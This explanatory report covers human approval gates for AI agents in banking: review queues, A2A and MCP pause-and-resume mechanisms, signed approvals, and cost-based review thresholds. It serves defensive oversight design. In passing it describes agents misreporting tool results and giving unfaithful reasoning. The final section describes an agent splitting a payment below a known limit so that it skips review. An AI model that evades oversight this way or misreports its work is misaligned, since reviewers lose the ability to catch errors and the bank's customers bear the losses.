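# Human oversight gates in agentic banking: paused tasks, review queues and decision thresholds

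## What is a human oversight gate, and where does it sit in a bank?

A human oversight gate is a point in an AI agent's task where a proposed action waits for a person's decision before it takes effect. In a bank the action might be a payment, a change to a customer's credit limit, a new fraud rule or the closing of a compliance alert. The person can approve the action, change it or refuse it.

In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52 percent of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents, though more than half of those firms were still running pilots, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval,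 according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the features that most definitions share: an agent can, to some degree, independently plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a chatbot, by contrast, as a system that gives a single output in response to a query. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to pay a supplier, it explains the procedure and the customer makes the payment. An agent given the same request can open the invoice, look up the supplier, check the balance and prepare the payment.

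Fixed automated rules are much older than agents, and banks depend on them. A standing order, for example, sends the same sum to the same account every month. Whoever wrote it can state in advance what it will do in every case. Nobody can do this for an agent, because agents are useful for handling requests that no one spelled out step by step. According to IMDA, most business systems combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

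The language model inside an agent produces only text, so it cannot move money by itself. It acts through tool calls. A tool is software that the bank has connected to the agent, such as a payee search or a payment system. A tool call is a structured request that names the tool and gives the values it needs, such as a payee, an account number, an amount and a date. Other software, which engineers call the harness, receives the request, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that supplies an agent's constraints and control points.

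A gate belongs in the harness, between the model's request and its execution. Writing "ask before paying anyone new" into the agent's instructions is much weaker, because nothing forces the model to comply. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an attacker can bypass a guardrail in the prompt and a model can lose track of it.

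Some controls in that gap involve no reviewer. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs a payroll agent under a ceiling that its human resources director sets before each monthly cycle, and the hardware blocks any transfer outside those terms. This is a hard limit rather than a gate, which would send a doubtful case to someone who could still approve it.

### Maker-checker

Banks applied a similar gate to people's work long before they had agents. Under maker-checker, also called dual control, dual approval or the four-eyes principle, one person enters a transaction and another approves it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citi, justifies the rule on the grounds that everyone eventually makes mistakes, however clever or well trained. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* defines the control as a guard against execution mistakes and insider fraud, and requires the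 checker to be independent of the maker and competent to judge the work.

Banks require two people, rather than one person checking twice, because the control is meant to stop fraud. According to the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* rules, conflicting duties without dual controls may let staff conceal losses as well as errors. Internal-control principles from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) include approvals and authorisations among the controls that belong in a bank's daily operations. Banking software builds in the two-person rule. In Oracle's corporate lending product, for example, another user with the right permissions has to authorise every operation, according to the manual's *Maker – Checker* entry.

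An agent can take the maker's place without any change to the written procedure, but the checker's work changes a good deal. A clerk's typing speed used to limit how many payments the checker had to read. Agents remove that limit. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers who face actions and outputs arriving faster than they can meaningfully review them.

Agents also change the paperwork that comes with a payment. A clerk's payment form has a payee, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. An agent can add a well-written paragraph on why the payment is correct, even when the payment is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Those studies concern users of generative AI in general, not bank staff, but a payments checker reads the same kind of prose. IMDA cautions that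 a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the paragraph may also misdescribe what the agent did.

Agents also tend to make different errors from clerks. Clerks swap two digits or pick the wrong line from a list, and experienced checkers know to look for that. Agents can call a tool that does not exist, pass wrong values to a real one or misreport what a tool returned. The June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also gives an example of agents that duplicate tasks, carry them out in the wrong order or act outside their assigned range. Some of these mistakes are not visible on an approval screen. A duplicate payment, for example, looks correct unless the checker can also see the first one.

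A checker who has sat beside a clerk for years also knows that clerk's weak spots. Similar knowledge of an agent can go out of date overnight. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's final report as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities may change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The FSB's June draft had suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees" as their use grows, but the October text dropped the phrase and, as CNA reported, asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans". The October wording is the better guide for maker-checker, because that control relies on the checker being able to roughly imagine the maker's mistakes and motives.

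Insider fraud also takes a different form with agents. An agent has no debts that might motivate fraud and no job whose loss might deter it, but an outsider who takes control of it gains all its access. Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) raised this risk in guidance covered by ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. They also warned that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

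Most writers on the subject worry about the checker's behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and IMDA notes that it is strongest where the system has performed reliably in the past. A bank reviewer who has seen an agent get four hundred payments right in a row therefore comes to expect that the next one will be right too.

### Before the action, after it, or only on a trigger

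A bank can require approval before every action. Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, works this way with source-of-wealth memos, which explain how a client acquired their wealth. In IMDA's case study, agents extract figures from tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft the memo. People check the work at critical points, including after the system assesses the income documents, and designated reviewers give the final approval. The agents make no credit, onboarding or risk decisions.

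Review after the action is the loosest design and, strictly speaking, not a gate, because the agent acts without waiting. Someone examines the work later, usually a sample of it. An agent might sort customers' payment enquiries and send each to the right team, while a supervisor reads fifty of them every Friday. A wrong label delays a customer, and the supervisor can have it corrected. With supplier payments, the same design would mostly find losses after they had happened, so IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval beforehand.

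Escalation on a trigger lies between the two. Most actions go straight through, and a rule picks out the ones that stop for review. An agent paying a company's regular bills might run unattended until it proposes a payment above £10,000. The Financial Stability Board's draft lists human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value as a control for agents that execute financial transactions. A new payee, a low confidence score or behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern can also be a trigger. This approach sharply reduces the reviewer's workload, but the bank's safety then depends on whether the rule picks the right cases.

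One organisation can use several designs at once. Dayos, a software company rather than a bank, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review would be. Its agent handles about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

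Policy documents use two terms for these arrangements. In the FSB's draft, human-in-the-loop means that a person approves every decision the AI makes, which suits work where accuracy matters more than speed. Human-on-the-loop means that a person intervenes periodically or only where necessary. The second term therefore covers both a payment that is paused because it reaches £10,000 and a payment that someone reviews a week later, a difference that matters greatly to the customer whose money is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues use human-in-the-loop more broadly, to include people who give feedback or label data. A bank that reports having a human in the loop therefore tells its customers little unless it also says which actions wait for a person's approval.

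### A payment of £18,500

Aldermoor Bank, a fictional bank, offers its business customers an agent that prepares supplier payments. One Monday, a furniture maker asks the agent to pay every invoice due that week. The agent calls one tool to read the firm's invoices and another to look up each supplier. The firm has never paid one of these suppliers, a timber merchant, before. The agent then calls the payment tool with the merchant's name and account details, the invoice number, a date and an amount of £18,500.

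The call first goes to a policy check, which is ordinary code with no language model in it that compares the values in the call with Aldermoor's rules. The bank requires a person to review every payment above £10,000 and every first payment to a new payee, so either rule alone would stop this one. The harness holds the call, marks the task as waiting for input and adds the case to the review queue, the list of paused cases for the bank's payments staff to review.

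A reviewer opens the case. Her screen shows the payee, the amount, the reason for the pause, a link to the invoice and the agent's explanation that the amount matches the invoice and payment is due on Thursday. If she approves, the harness releases the call and the payment system sends the money. If she refuses, the harness discards the call and returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its request. She may also correct a value and approve the corrected payment. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that a bank can ask for a written justification with the decision. The FSB's draft mentions a stricter arrangement, in which the agent has no direct access to the payment system and a person must execute the payment.

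Suppose the invoice is really for £1,850.00 and the agent has misplaced the decimal point. The gate saves the furniture maker £16,650 only if three conditions hold.

- The wrong payment has to reach a person. Here it does. Had the merchant been a familiar supplier and the limit £20,000, the money would have gone straight out, as it would if the agent had a second tool that could move money with no policy check in front of it.

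- The person has to recognise the error. If the reviewer reads only the explanation, she sees a payment that matches its invoice. If she opens the invoice, she sees £1,850. Her choice depends on how much time she has, how the screen presents the case and how far automation bias has set in.

- The refusal has to take effect. An agent that still has an unpaid invoice on its list may propose the same payment again an hour later, to a different reviewer. Or nobody answers, and a badly designed timer releases the payment at the end of the day. IMDA's recommendation for unreachable supervisors is to deny the action by default.

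Because each condition applies only to the cases that survived the one before, the shares multiply:

share of wrong payments stopped = share that reach a reviewer × catch rate × share of refusals that hold

The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, out of those that reach the reviewer. If, for illustration, 90 percent of wrong payments reach a reviewer, the catch rate is 70 percent, and 98 percent of refused payments stay blocked, the gate stops about 62 of every 100 wrong payments. Keeping every refused payment blocked would stop one more. Raising the catch rate to 90 percent would stop about 18 more. Sending every wrong payment to a reviewer would stop about seven more, but only if the longer queue did not make reviewers less careful.

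## How does an agent's task stop for a person and start again?

Aldermoor's reviewer may not open the £18,500 case for several hours. By then the agent's program has probably stopped, and the bank may have restarted the server it ran on. The bank therefore has to save what the agent proposed, why it stopped and what answer would let it continue, so that another process can resume the task later.

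A bank can build its own way to pause and resume a task inside the harness, but two open standards now provide common ways to do it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers work that one agent or application hands to another agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's calls to its tools. Both are general-purpose, and their examples involve booking flights and setting up databases. The payment examples below apply their rules to a fictional bank.

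### The nine task states of A2A

Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). A client sends a message to a server, and the server can respond by opening a task, a piece of work with its own ID. At Aldermoor, the client is the bank's business-banking application, and the server is the payment agent and its harness. A task is always in one of nine states. The table leaves out the prefix TASK_STATE_, which A2A puts before each state's name.

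| Group | States | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | SUBMITTED, WORKING | The agent carries on, pauses or ends the task |
| Interrupted | INPUT_REQUIRED, AUTH_REQUIRED | Work resumes after an answer, or the task ends |
| Terminal | COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED, REJECTED | Nothing; more work needs a new task |
| Unspecified | UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown |

A task usually moves from SUBMITTED to WORKING, and from there to an interrupted or a terminal state. The client can ask to cancel a task that has not ended, but the server may be unable to comply, for instance because the payment has already gone. Terminal states are final, so a client that sends a message to a completed task or tries to cancel it gets an error. If Aldermoor cancels an unanswered payment on Monday evening, a reviewer who clicks "approve" on Tuesday morning cannot revive it. The agent has to open a new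 task, and the new payment goes through the bank's checks again.

No task state is specific to a reviewer's refusal. REJECTED means the agent decided not to do the work, and CANCELED means the task stopped before completion for whatever reason. A bank that wants to count the wrong payments its reviewers stop has to record refusals separately, because the task states don't distinguish them from other endings.

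If the agent put all of the furniture maker's invoices into one task, a question about the timber merchant would make the whole batch appear paused. A2A lets a client group related tasks under a shared context ID, so Aldermoor could instead open one task per payment and still show the customer a single batch.

The client learns of the first pause easily. By default, its original request stays open until the task either ends or reaches an interrupted state, so the pause arrives as the reply. Ghumare warns that this default is a likely cause of timeouts on long jobs, and a client can switch it off. For later changes A2A offers three methods:

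- With polling, the client asks for the task's state at intervals. This works from behind a firewall that lets nothing in, but the client hears of a change late.

- With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and receives each change as it happens.

- With a webhook, the server sends each change to a web address that the client registered earlier, and no connection stays open.

A webhook suits a payment that may wait all afternoon. It still needs an occasional poll as a backup, because A2A requires only one delivery attempt and allows the server to stop trying after repeated failures.

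Clients can also list tasks by state, but the list puts the most recently changed tasks first and shows at most 50 unless the client asks for more. On a busy day, a bank that used only the first page as its review queue would hide the payments that had waited longest.

### Missing information, missing credentials and a manager's approval

Suppose the scanned invoice cuts off the timber merchant's sort code. The agent cannot fill in the payment, so it sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches a question. The application asks the furniture maker and sends the answer in a new message with the same task ID. Without some of its required fields, that message looks like this:

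```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "taskId": "task-7731",
    "parts": [{ "text": "The sort code is 00-00-00." }]
  }
}
```

The server finds task-7731, loads the saved work and sets the task back to WORKING. If no such task exists, the server must return an error and must not open a new task under that ID.

In another case, the agent knows what to do but lacks access, for example because its login to the merchant's invoice portal may have expired. The task should then enter the AUTH_REQUIRED state. The client obtains a new credential and normally sends it to the agent through a separate secure channel, so that it doesn't pass through any other agents in between. A product from the software company MuleSoft works similarly. When a request arrives without a second access token, the product returns an auth-required task with the original task ID.

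A manager's approval also belongs under AUTH_REQUIRED, although the name does not suggest it. The one-line definition of the state mentions only authentication, and in version 0.2.1 of A2A, from 2025, the state covered only additional credentials. The longer v1.0 text on authorisation within a task adds human approval before a destructive action as an example. If the merchant is called Westbrook Timber, the paused payment looks roughly like this:

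```json
{
  "id": "task-7731",
  "contextId": "supplier-run-12",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "parts": [{ "text": "Paying £18,500.00 to Westbrook Timber needs approval." }]
    }
  }
}
```

The approval can then reach the agent by a separate route, and the agent may continue without another message from the client. The client therefore has to keep monitoring the task, or it may miss the restart.

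A bank could also use INPUT_REQUIRED for approvals, but this is riskier because the answer would arrive as an ordinary message. The furniture maker's "yes, go ahead" would then look much like a decision from the bank's reviewer.

AUTH_REQUIRED can pass up a chain of agents. If the payment agent works for a bookkeeping agent, which works for the application, each can pause its task until the request reaches someone authorized to decide.

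A2A standardises this stop, but a working draft of its specification leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can withdraw it. The draft also forbids agents to treat the change of state as permission in itself, or to assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes the draft in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

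A2A's task record has fields for IDs, status, message history, results and free-form extra data. It has no dedicated field for a payee, an amount, a reviewer or a deadline, so the bank has to add all four.

An input-required state pauses a task but does not select which tasks to pause. At Aldermoor, the policy check selects them before the state changes. If its rules miss a wrong payment, the task goes from WORKING to COMPLETED and its history looks normal.

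### A tool call that stops and starts again

The pause can also begin at the tool. The software in front of Aldermoor's payment system can hold a payment until someone approves it, whichever agent requested it. In MCP terms, this software is the server and the agent's harness is the client.

Until this year, many systems paused for a person by holding a connection open. Caldeira's *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (2026) describes how the server sent its question through that connection and kept the half-finished call in memory, so the answer had to return to the same machine. If a network device closed the idle connection, or an update restarted the machine while the reviewer was reading, the paused call could be lost. Caldeira considers the design fine on a laptop but fragile in a company's data centre.

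The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 ended this practice. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server no longer sends questions in the middle of a call. It finishes its reply with a request for more information, and the client later makes the call again with the answers. When Aldermoor's agent calls the payment tool, the server replies:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
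    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approve_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay £18,500.00 to Westbrook Timber?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
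        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
  }
}
```

The field inputRequests holds the questions, here a form with one yes-or-no answer. The field requestState holds whatever the server will need in order to continue, packed into a string that means nothing to the client. The client has to return that string unchanged. It saves the string with the original call and adds the case to the review queue. Once the reviewer has approved, it sends:

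```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Westbrook Timber",
      "sortCode": "00-00-00",
      "account": "12345678",
      "amount": "18500.00"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "approve_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
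  }
}
```

The second request repeats the original call, with the same tool and values, and adds the answer and the saved string. The server checks the string, makes the payment and returns an ordinary result. It does not need to store the first call, so any machine that can verify the string can finish the job. Caldeira built a demonstration of the pattern for a database change, not a payment. It ran on a single server, so it showed the two separate requests but not a handover between machines.

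If nobody answers, the client never makes the second call, so the server never pays. Because there is no paused payment, a faulty timer cannot release one.

Packing everything into a string works best for short waits. For longer ones, Chang and McCaffrey's *Tasks Extension* (2026) describes an MCP extension that creates a lasting task. The server must save the task durably before it returns a task ID. The client should store this ID somewhere that survives a crash. It checks the task's status at intervals, and when the status is input_required, it collects the answers and sends them in an update.

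The extension also gives every question in a task a label that the server may never reuse. Suppose a reviewer approves £18,500, and the agent then corrects the amount, which leads to a second question. A delayed copy of the first approval cannot count as an answer to the second question because the labels differ.

None of this ensures that a reviewer looks at the payment. *Multi-round-trip requests*, the guide to Model Context Protocol's Python library, includes a sample client that answers the server's question with a fixed line of code, which returns "accept" and a preset value without showing anyone the question. The sample only chooses a database region, but a careless developer could approve payments the same way, and the reply would not show whether a person had seen the question.

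### Tying an approval to one payment

An approval to pay Westbrook Timber should not work for another payee or amount. The weak point is the requestState string, which leaves the server and comes back hours later through software that an attacker may control.

Under the MCP specification, servers must treat the returned string as hostile input. If the string affects what someone is allowed to do, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check, such as a signature that only the server's secret key can produce, and reject any string that fails. The server should also include in the string the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of the important values in the call. If the agent asks for approval of £18,500 to Westbrook Timber and then repeats the call with a different account number, the digests do not match and the server rejects the call.

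These checks protect the server's own string but do not show who gave the approval. The client sends the word "accept", and the server is probably checking the identity of the agent's harness, not the reviewer's. For maker-checker, a bank therefore needs separate proof of the reviewer's decision.

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way to provide it. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not yet a standard. At Aldermoor it would work like this:

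1. The agent asks the payment system to pay Westbrook Timber.

2. The payment system refuses for now and returns a signed description of the payment, called a challenge.

3. The agent passes the challenge on without changing it, and the client sends it to a separate authorisation server.

4. The authorisation server works out who may approve this payment and obtains that person's decision.

5. If the answer is yes, it issues an access token that describes the approved payment and carries the same transaction number.

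6. The agent tries again with the token, and the payment system pays only if the token authorises that payment.

The draft also bars the client from relying on the agent's description of the payment. The facts on the reviewer's screen must come from the signed challenge or the payment system's records, and anything the agent writes is only advisory. This may be the proposal's most useful rule for a bank, because the agent can no longer hide a different payee behind a persuasive description.

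The challenge would not reveal the misplaced decimal point. It would correctly show £18,500, the amount in the agent's payment request, and only the invoice shows £1,850.

The draft's example is a £5,000 payment that names the recipient but gives no account number. A bank should include the account number, because someone who has tampered with the supplier's bank details would leave the name and amount unchanged.

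Current products offer less than this. AGNTCY says its service can require approval before an agent uses a particular tool. The reviewer gets a notification showing the caller, the recipient and the tool. The service does not yet issue approvals tied to a single task.

### Expiry, retries and changed facts

A bank should set two separate time limits for each approval. The first is how long a case may wait for a reviewer, and the second is how long the system may act on the approval after the reviewer gives it.

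Caldeira's demonstration and the example in the OAuth draft use a five-minute limit. That is enough for someone already looking at the screen, but far too short for a review queue. Aldermoor could keep the case in its own database and request a fresh challenge when the reviewer opens it. The case could then wait until the evening, if the rules on how long a bank may hold a payment allow it, and the approval would still expire within minutes.

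If either time limit passes, the payment should not go out. In Caldeira's demonstration, the server denies the action if the saved string is invalid or out of date. Under the MCP task extension, a server may mark a task as failed once its lifetime has passed and then delete it. The bank should therefore keep its own record of the case, because it will need to explain to the furniture maker why the merchant wasn't paid.

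A payment can still go out twice before the approval expires. Suppose the reviewer approves at 15:02. The client repeats the call and the payment system sends £18,500, but the connection fails before the result gets back, so the client sends the call again. The string is genuine, the values match and the five minutes have not passed, so every check described so far succeeds a second time. The MCP specification notes this risk and leaves it to the server to enforce single use.

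Message identifiers do not guarantee that a server will detect a repeated call. MCP requires the client to use a new request ID when it repeats a call. A2A allows a server to use the message ID to detect duplicates but does not require it.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique reference for one intended payment, however many times the request arrives. Aldermoor would create the key before the pause and save it with the case. When the payment system pays, it stores the key and the result together. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again.

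The key doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent proposes the same payment again as a new task, because the new task gets a new key. Aldermoor therefore also needs to check whether it has already paid the supplier for this invoice.

Facts can change during the wait as well. At 11:00 the furniture maker has £30,000 in its account, and by 16:00 it has £9,000. A colleague may have paid the merchant by hand. The merchant may have been added to a sanctions list, or the bank may have withdrawn the agent's permission to make payments.

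The bank should repeat these checks just before it pays. AGNTCY's service, for example, applies its rules on each call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for the agent's access token to be renewed. If something material has changed, the case should go back to the reviewer for a new decision, because her earlier approval was based on the old facts.

Aldermoor should also save the merchant's actual account number in the call, not just a link to the supplier's record. With a link, someone could change the record after the approval, and the money would go to an account that the reviewer never saw. If the record later shows a different number from the saved one, Aldermoor should stop the payment and ask for approval again.

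### Older states in banking and workflow software

Banks had solved several of these problems before agents arrived. The UK's Open Banking standard lets customers pay through apps that their bank does not run. The app first registers a payment consent with the bank, stating the payee and the amount. The consent's status starts as AwaitingAuthorisation. The customer then logs in to the bank and approves or refuses the consent, which changes its status to Authorised or Rejected. If the customer approves, the app submits the payment, and the bank checks that its details match the consent. The consent then becomes Consumed, and the app cannot use it again.

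A2A has no equivalent of Open Banking's Consumed status. Its states describe the progress of the work, while Open Banking's describe the permission, and a bank that uses agents needs a record of both. For business accounts that require several signatures, Open Banking also has the status AwaitingFurtherAuthorisation, and the bank can report how many approvals it needs and has received. The standard requires idempotency keys for payment requests too, and the bank must recognise a repeated key for 24 hours.

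Open Banking asks customers to confirm their own payments, whereas WS-HumanTask is closer to a system for managing a team of bank reviewers. It is an older specification from the standards body OASIS for work that software hands to people. A task becomes Ready when someone can take it, Reserved when one person claims it and InProgress when that person starts. It can then end as Completed or Failed, among other states. The specification also allows people to be barred from a particular task, which suits maker-checker, and supports deadlines that trigger a reminder or pass the work to someone else.

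In A2A, all three stages before completion would appear as AUTH_REQUIRED. Aldermoor could not tell from the task state whether the £18,500 payment was still waiting for a reviewer or already open on someone's screen, and two reviewers might work on it at once. A bank that adopts A2A still needs its own queue software with states like these. The software can also record how long each reviewer had a case open, but a case can go from InProgress to Completed in a few seconds without anyone opening the invoice.

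## How does a money threshold decide which cases a person sees?

Aldermoor's policy check sends every payment above £10,000 to a reviewer. A bank might choose a round limit like this out of custom, or to match the number of cases its staff can handle. It can also calculate a limit by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### The break-even amount

The calculation needs five quantities:

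- p is the chance that a proposed payment is wrong.
- d is the reviewer's catch rate.
- s is the share of the money that nobody can recover once a wrong payment has gone out.
- A is the amount of the payment.
- c is the cost of one review, mostly staff time.

Without a review, a payment of amount A loses p × s × A on average. A review prevents a share d of that loss, so it pays for itself when

p × d × s × A > c

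Dividing both sides by p × d × s gives the break-even threshold:

A = c / (p × d × s)

Suppose that 1 payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.2%), that 60 percent of the money in a wrong payment cannot be recovered, and that a review costs £6 (ten minutes of work at £36 an hour). If reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong payments, the threshold is 6 / (0.002 × 0.8 × 0.6), which is £6,250. If they catch only 20 percent, the threshold rises to £25,000.

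When reviewers catch fewer errors, the threshold should be higher. At a 20 percent catch rate, reviewing a £10,000 payment costs £6 and saves £2.40 on average, so a lower threshold only adds more reviews that lose money. A manager who learns that her staff miss most errors will probably want to send them more cases, but she would do better to raise the catch rate first. The catch rate is also the hardest of the five quantities to know, because the bank sees the errors that reviewers stop and learns of the others only when somebody complains.

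Some losses will occur below any threshold. If Aldermoor makes 100,000 payments averaging £400 without review, it can expect to lose 0.2% × 60% of the £40 million total, or £48,000. Reviewing them all would cost £600,000 and, at an 80% catch rate, save £38,400, so on these figures the bank is right to make these payments without review.

The £48,000 is only an average, though, and an agent's errors can cluster. Different clerks make different mistakes, but an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier. If it overpays 3,000 invoices by £40 each, the overpayments total £120,000, even though no single payment comes near the limit. The bank therefore needs to check a sample of the payments below the limit afterwards.

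### What the formula leaves out

If holding a payment for review costs the customer £2 on average, in late fees or lost discounts, that £2 should be counted along with the £6.

Reviewers also refuse payments that were correct. Suppose they do this to 0.5 percent of correct payments, and each mistake costs £200 in phone calls, late deliveries and goodwill. Review then pays when

p × d × s × A > c + w + (1 − p) × f × k

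where w is the cost of delay, f is the share of correct payments that reviewers refuse, and k is the cost of each wrongful refusal. Wrongful refusals add about £1 to the cost of every review. With the delay included, the break-even threshold at an 80 percent catch rate rises from £6,250 to about £9,400.

Even if staff refuse only 0.5 percent of correct payments, most of their refusals can be mistakes, because correct payments vastly outnumber wrong ones. If the same staff reviewed 100,000 payments, they would stop 160 of the 200 wrong ones and 499 of the 99,800 correct ones, so about three out of four refusals would be mistakes.

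The formula also uses a single error rate for payments of every size, which is unlikely to be accurate. A misplaced decimal point that turns £1,850 into £18,500 takes the payment above the limit, so overpayments will be more common there than below it. Other errors depend on who sends the invoices. If small suppliers send handwritten ones, the agent might get 1 percent of payments between £2,000 and £5,000 wrong, but only 0.1 percent of those between £5,000 and £8,000. Review would then be worth its cost in the lower band but not in the higher one, and a single limit could not send the lower band to review without also sending the higher one.

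### Signature checks on cheques

American banks faced the same trade-off with cheques decades ago. An employee can compare the signature on a cheque with a sample on file, but a large bank receives too many cheques to do this for all of them. In the 1984 Oregon case *Medford Irr. Dist. v. Western Bank*, the bank's computer normally paid every cheque under $5,000 and set aside the larger ones for individual review. The bank had concluded that reviewing every cheque would be too expensive and would turn up few forgeries.

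*Wilder Binding v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* (1990), an Illinois Supreme Court decision, describes a similar system with a $1,000 limit. Oak Park processed between 8,000 and 11,000 cheques a day, of which 650 to 750 were above the limit. Five full-time employees and some part-timers checked the signatures on those cheques, and a sorting machine sent the rest, about 93 percent, straight to payment.

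Other banks chose very different limits. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, mentions $500 in Kansas and Nebraska and $25,000 to $50,000 in New York City. Local custom probably accounts for much of this difference, since wages and fraud rates could hardly explain a hundredfold gap and the writer advises the questioner to ask what nearby banks do. The writer also acknowledges that bookkeepers are not signature experts and may miss a fairly good forgery, so the catch rate above the limit may have been low too.

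Courts disagreed on whether a bank could pay cheques that nobody had looked at. The Oregon court held that Western Bank had failed to use ordinary care, and the Appellate Court of Illinois followed that decision in *Wilder Binding Co. v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* (1988). The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the appellate ruling in 1990 and left a trial court to decide whether Oak Park had followed general banking usage, which would count as initial evidence of ordinary care.

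A revision of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model commercial law that US states enact, then favoured the banks. Under section 3-103, which Illinois adopted as *810 ILCS 5/3-103*, a bank that processes a cheque by automated means does not have to examine it, provided that skipping the examination does not violate the bank's own procedures and those procedures do not differ unreasonably from general banking usage. According to the official comment on a related section, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own code, the reason is to handle a great volume of items at a lower cost to all customers.

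Even with this rule, banks are generally liable for paying forged cheques. According to the comment, the definition matters only in the small share of cases where a customer's failure to examine its statements has led to a loss. The rule covers cheques and similar instruments, not payments that an AI agent proposes, so it is a precedent for the reasoning but does not legally protect a bank that uses such agents.

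Justice Calvo of Illinois, dissenting in 1990, thought the appeal to common practice was circular and argued that an industry should not be able to set standards that protect it from liability. In a later case about cheques deposited at cash machines, a judge of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2018) was also uneasy, finding it "disconcerting" that at least one major bank did not compare the payee with the endorser on cheques below a set amount.

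The Appellate Court had also asked who should pay for errors below the threshold. It accepted that a bank could use automatic sorters if it absorbed the cost of the occasional forgery, but it called passing that cost on to customers improper. The higher court reversed the ruling, but who bears the losses still affects the threshold. If Aldermoor's customers bore half of the unrecoverable losses and the bank counted only its own half, s would fall from 60 to 30 percent and the threshold would double to £12,500, so the bank would review fewer payments.

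### Payments just below the line

In the Illinois case, the firm's bookkeeper forged 42 cheques to herself over about six months, for a total of $25,254.78. Each was for less than $1,000 and fell under the limit. She also reviewed the firm's bank statements, so the second safeguard failed too. In the Oregon case, a bookkeeper's forgeries were also all below the bank's limit. Neither ruling establishes that the bookkeeper knew the limit.

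People who know a limit have a reason to stay under it. At Aldermoor, someone paying £10,001 has to wait and answer questions, and may be refused, while a payment of £9,999 goes straight through. A thief gains most from lowering the payment by £2, but an honest buyer in a hurry also gains. Economists call the resulting cluster of transactions just below the limit "bunching".

The best-known example in banking is a 1970 US rule that requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums into smaller ones to avoid the report, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2023).

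Bunching can be very large even among officials. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines Colombian public procurement, which has one value limit for small purchases and a higher one for full tenders. The number of purchases jumps in the last five percent below each limit and drops sharply just above it. The excess makes up an estimated 86 percent of purchases in that band below the lower limit and 63 percent below the higher one. About a quarter of the excess at the lower limit was exactly at the limit, which the law allows.

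Keeping thresholds secret may help prevent customers from splitting transactions to stay below them. Jensen and colleagues looked for bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that keeps its money-laundering alert thresholds confidential. They fitted a smooth curve to transactions well away from a threshold, then looked for a surplus just below it and a gap just above. They found neither, and the pattern of transactions did not change when the bank moved a threshold. In simulations, the method detected splitting that affected 0.5 percent of transactions, and sometimes as little as 0.1 percent, so the method could have missed rarer splitting. Jensen worked at the bank, but the team published its tool, so other banks can repeat the test on their own data.

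None of this evidence concerns AI agents, but an agent could produce the same pattern with no dishonest motive. If it has to settle an £18,500 invoice by Thursday and its instructions mention a £10,000 limit, two payments of £9,250 would complete the task without a pause. Aldermoor can keep the limit in the policy check and out of the agent's instructions, although the agent may still infer it from which payments are paused. Reviewing a small random share of payments below the limit also helps, because then a payment of any amount might be reviewed.

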